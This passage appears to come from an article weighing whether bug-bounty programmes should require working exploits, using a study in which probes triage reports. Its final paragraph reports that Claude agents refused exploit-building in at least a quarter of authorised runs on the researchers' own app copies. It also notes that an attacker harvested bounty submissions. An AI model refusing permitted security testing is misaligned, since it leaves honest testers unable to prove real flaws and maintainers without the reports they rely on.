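Zhang and colleagues took about 30 hours per app to write the probes, even with AI coding tools. If reviewing a report by hand takes two hours, and the probes could replace that review completely, they would save as much time as they took to write after 15 reports. In practice the saving would be smaller, since someone has to update the probes as the app changes and still look at the reports that pass. A large project with a long queue would probably benefit, but a volunteer who receives a few reports a year might not.

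Probes would also miss some real flaws, as they missed about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' own exploits. Using probes to decide which reports to read first would therefore be safer than rejecting every report that fails.

Asking for a working exploit with every report also creates a security risk. Anthropic says that one ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions to prepare attacks on specific companies. The same attacker claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Unfixed reports are already valuable to such an attacker, and tested exploits would make them more so. Platforms that require exploits would have to restrict access to them, and maintainers would need to run them in an isolated environment.

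The proposal also conflicts with the safeguards on AI models. Maintainers would give priority to reports with a working exploit, but building exploits is the part of the work that model providers have the most reason to restrict. Zhang and colleagues had permission and were testing their own copies of the apps, yet they met refusals in at least a quarter of their runs with each Claude agent. An honest tester in the same position could find a real flaw but be unable to prove it, and maintainers would then give the report low priority.
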